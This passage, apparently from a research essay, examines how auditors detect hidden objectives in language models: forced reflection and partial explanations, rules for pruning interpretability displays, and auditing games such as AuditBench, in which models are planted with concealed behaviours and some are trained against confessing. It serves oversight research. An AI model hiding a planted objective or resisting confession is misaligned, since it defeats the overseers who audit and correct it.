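| Explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forced reflection | 48% | 27% |
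| No AI | – | 49% |

Forced reflection helped people on the meals the AI got wrong, but people with no AI did much better on them. Across all the meals, forced reflection made no significant difference to accuracy compared with showing the explanation at once. It helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others. People tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system most, so an auditor's satisfaction with a tool is a poor reason to choose it.

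The picture of the meal contained the evidence that the AI was wrong, but a pruned display may leave out the dangerous path. Asking auditors to commit themselves first therefore seems more promising than making them wait, if they write down the dangers they want to rule out before they see the display. They could then check whether the display was relevant to each one. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it works only for dangers the auditors can think of.

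According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much friction can also increase mental load and reduce performance or trust. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested these methods in single sessions. Auditors who have to fill in the same form hundreds of times may stop reflecting as they do it.

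### Can a partial explanation work better?

Leaving out part of an explanation can make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a graph. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received an AI suggestion with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

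People relied less on wrong suggestions when they had a partial explanation than when they had none, and full explanations worked better still. The result supports giving some explanation over giving none, but it doesn't support cutting a full explanation that people can manage to read. Participants could also work out the missing parts by adding up the remaining distances or rereading the sentence, but an auditor who has four of six causal paths can't work out the other two from the approval.

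### Measuring the bias with planted flaws

Researchers could compare these remedies by running the earlier experiment, which varies only the selection rule, on models with and without a planted flaw. The first step needs no auditors, because a program can count how often each rule displays the planted path. Auditors need that rate to interpret a display that shows no flaw. Barez and colleagues suggest a harsher version for automated tools, in which testers build features designed to attract a misleading description and check whether the tool produces that description.

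Researchers next need to find out what auditors do with the displays. They have to measure false alarms as well as detection, because a rule that makes auditors suspicious of everything will catch more dangerous models but also flag more safe ones. The figures below are invented and again assume that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous.

| Selection rule | Dangerous models rejected | Safe models rejected | Dangerous models approved, per 100 audits | Safe models rejected, per 100 audits |
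|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 30% | 10% | 14 | 8 |
| Harm-weighted | 70% | 25% | 6 | 20 |

The largest-first rule leads to fewer mistakes than the harm-weighted rule, 22 compared with 26. But if approving a dangerous model is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the harm-weighted rule is clearly better, with a total harm of 74 compared with 134.

Auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden objective or behaviour and challenge others to find it, provide much of what such an experiment needs. Wu and Che cite a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues as one of several studies of whether auditors can trace a hidden objective by questioning the model, analysing data and examining its internal features.

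AuditBench compared 13 sets of tools on a much larger collection of models. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 percent. A tool that listed active internal features made little difference.

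That feature tool made its own selection by taking the 50 strongest features at each token, then discarding any token whose features shared no common theme, on the assumption that these tokens were noise. Either step could easily remove a brief, unusual cause of the model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the tools and the training methods, but did not compare different selection rules for the same features. All 56 of their models had a hidden behaviour, so the main results include no false-alarm rate for clean models. The auditor was also an AI, and people might use the same evidence differently.

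The way researchers plant a flaw can affect the results as much as the tool does. The best tool succeeded in over 80 percent of attempts on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, also appeared in ordinary replies. A fair test of selection would need flaws that have little effect on most outputs but a decisive effect on a few.

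Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, so a harm-weighted rule has an unfair advantage if the same people write the harm scores. To avoid this, one team could write the scores and another team, which has not seen them, could choose the flaws.
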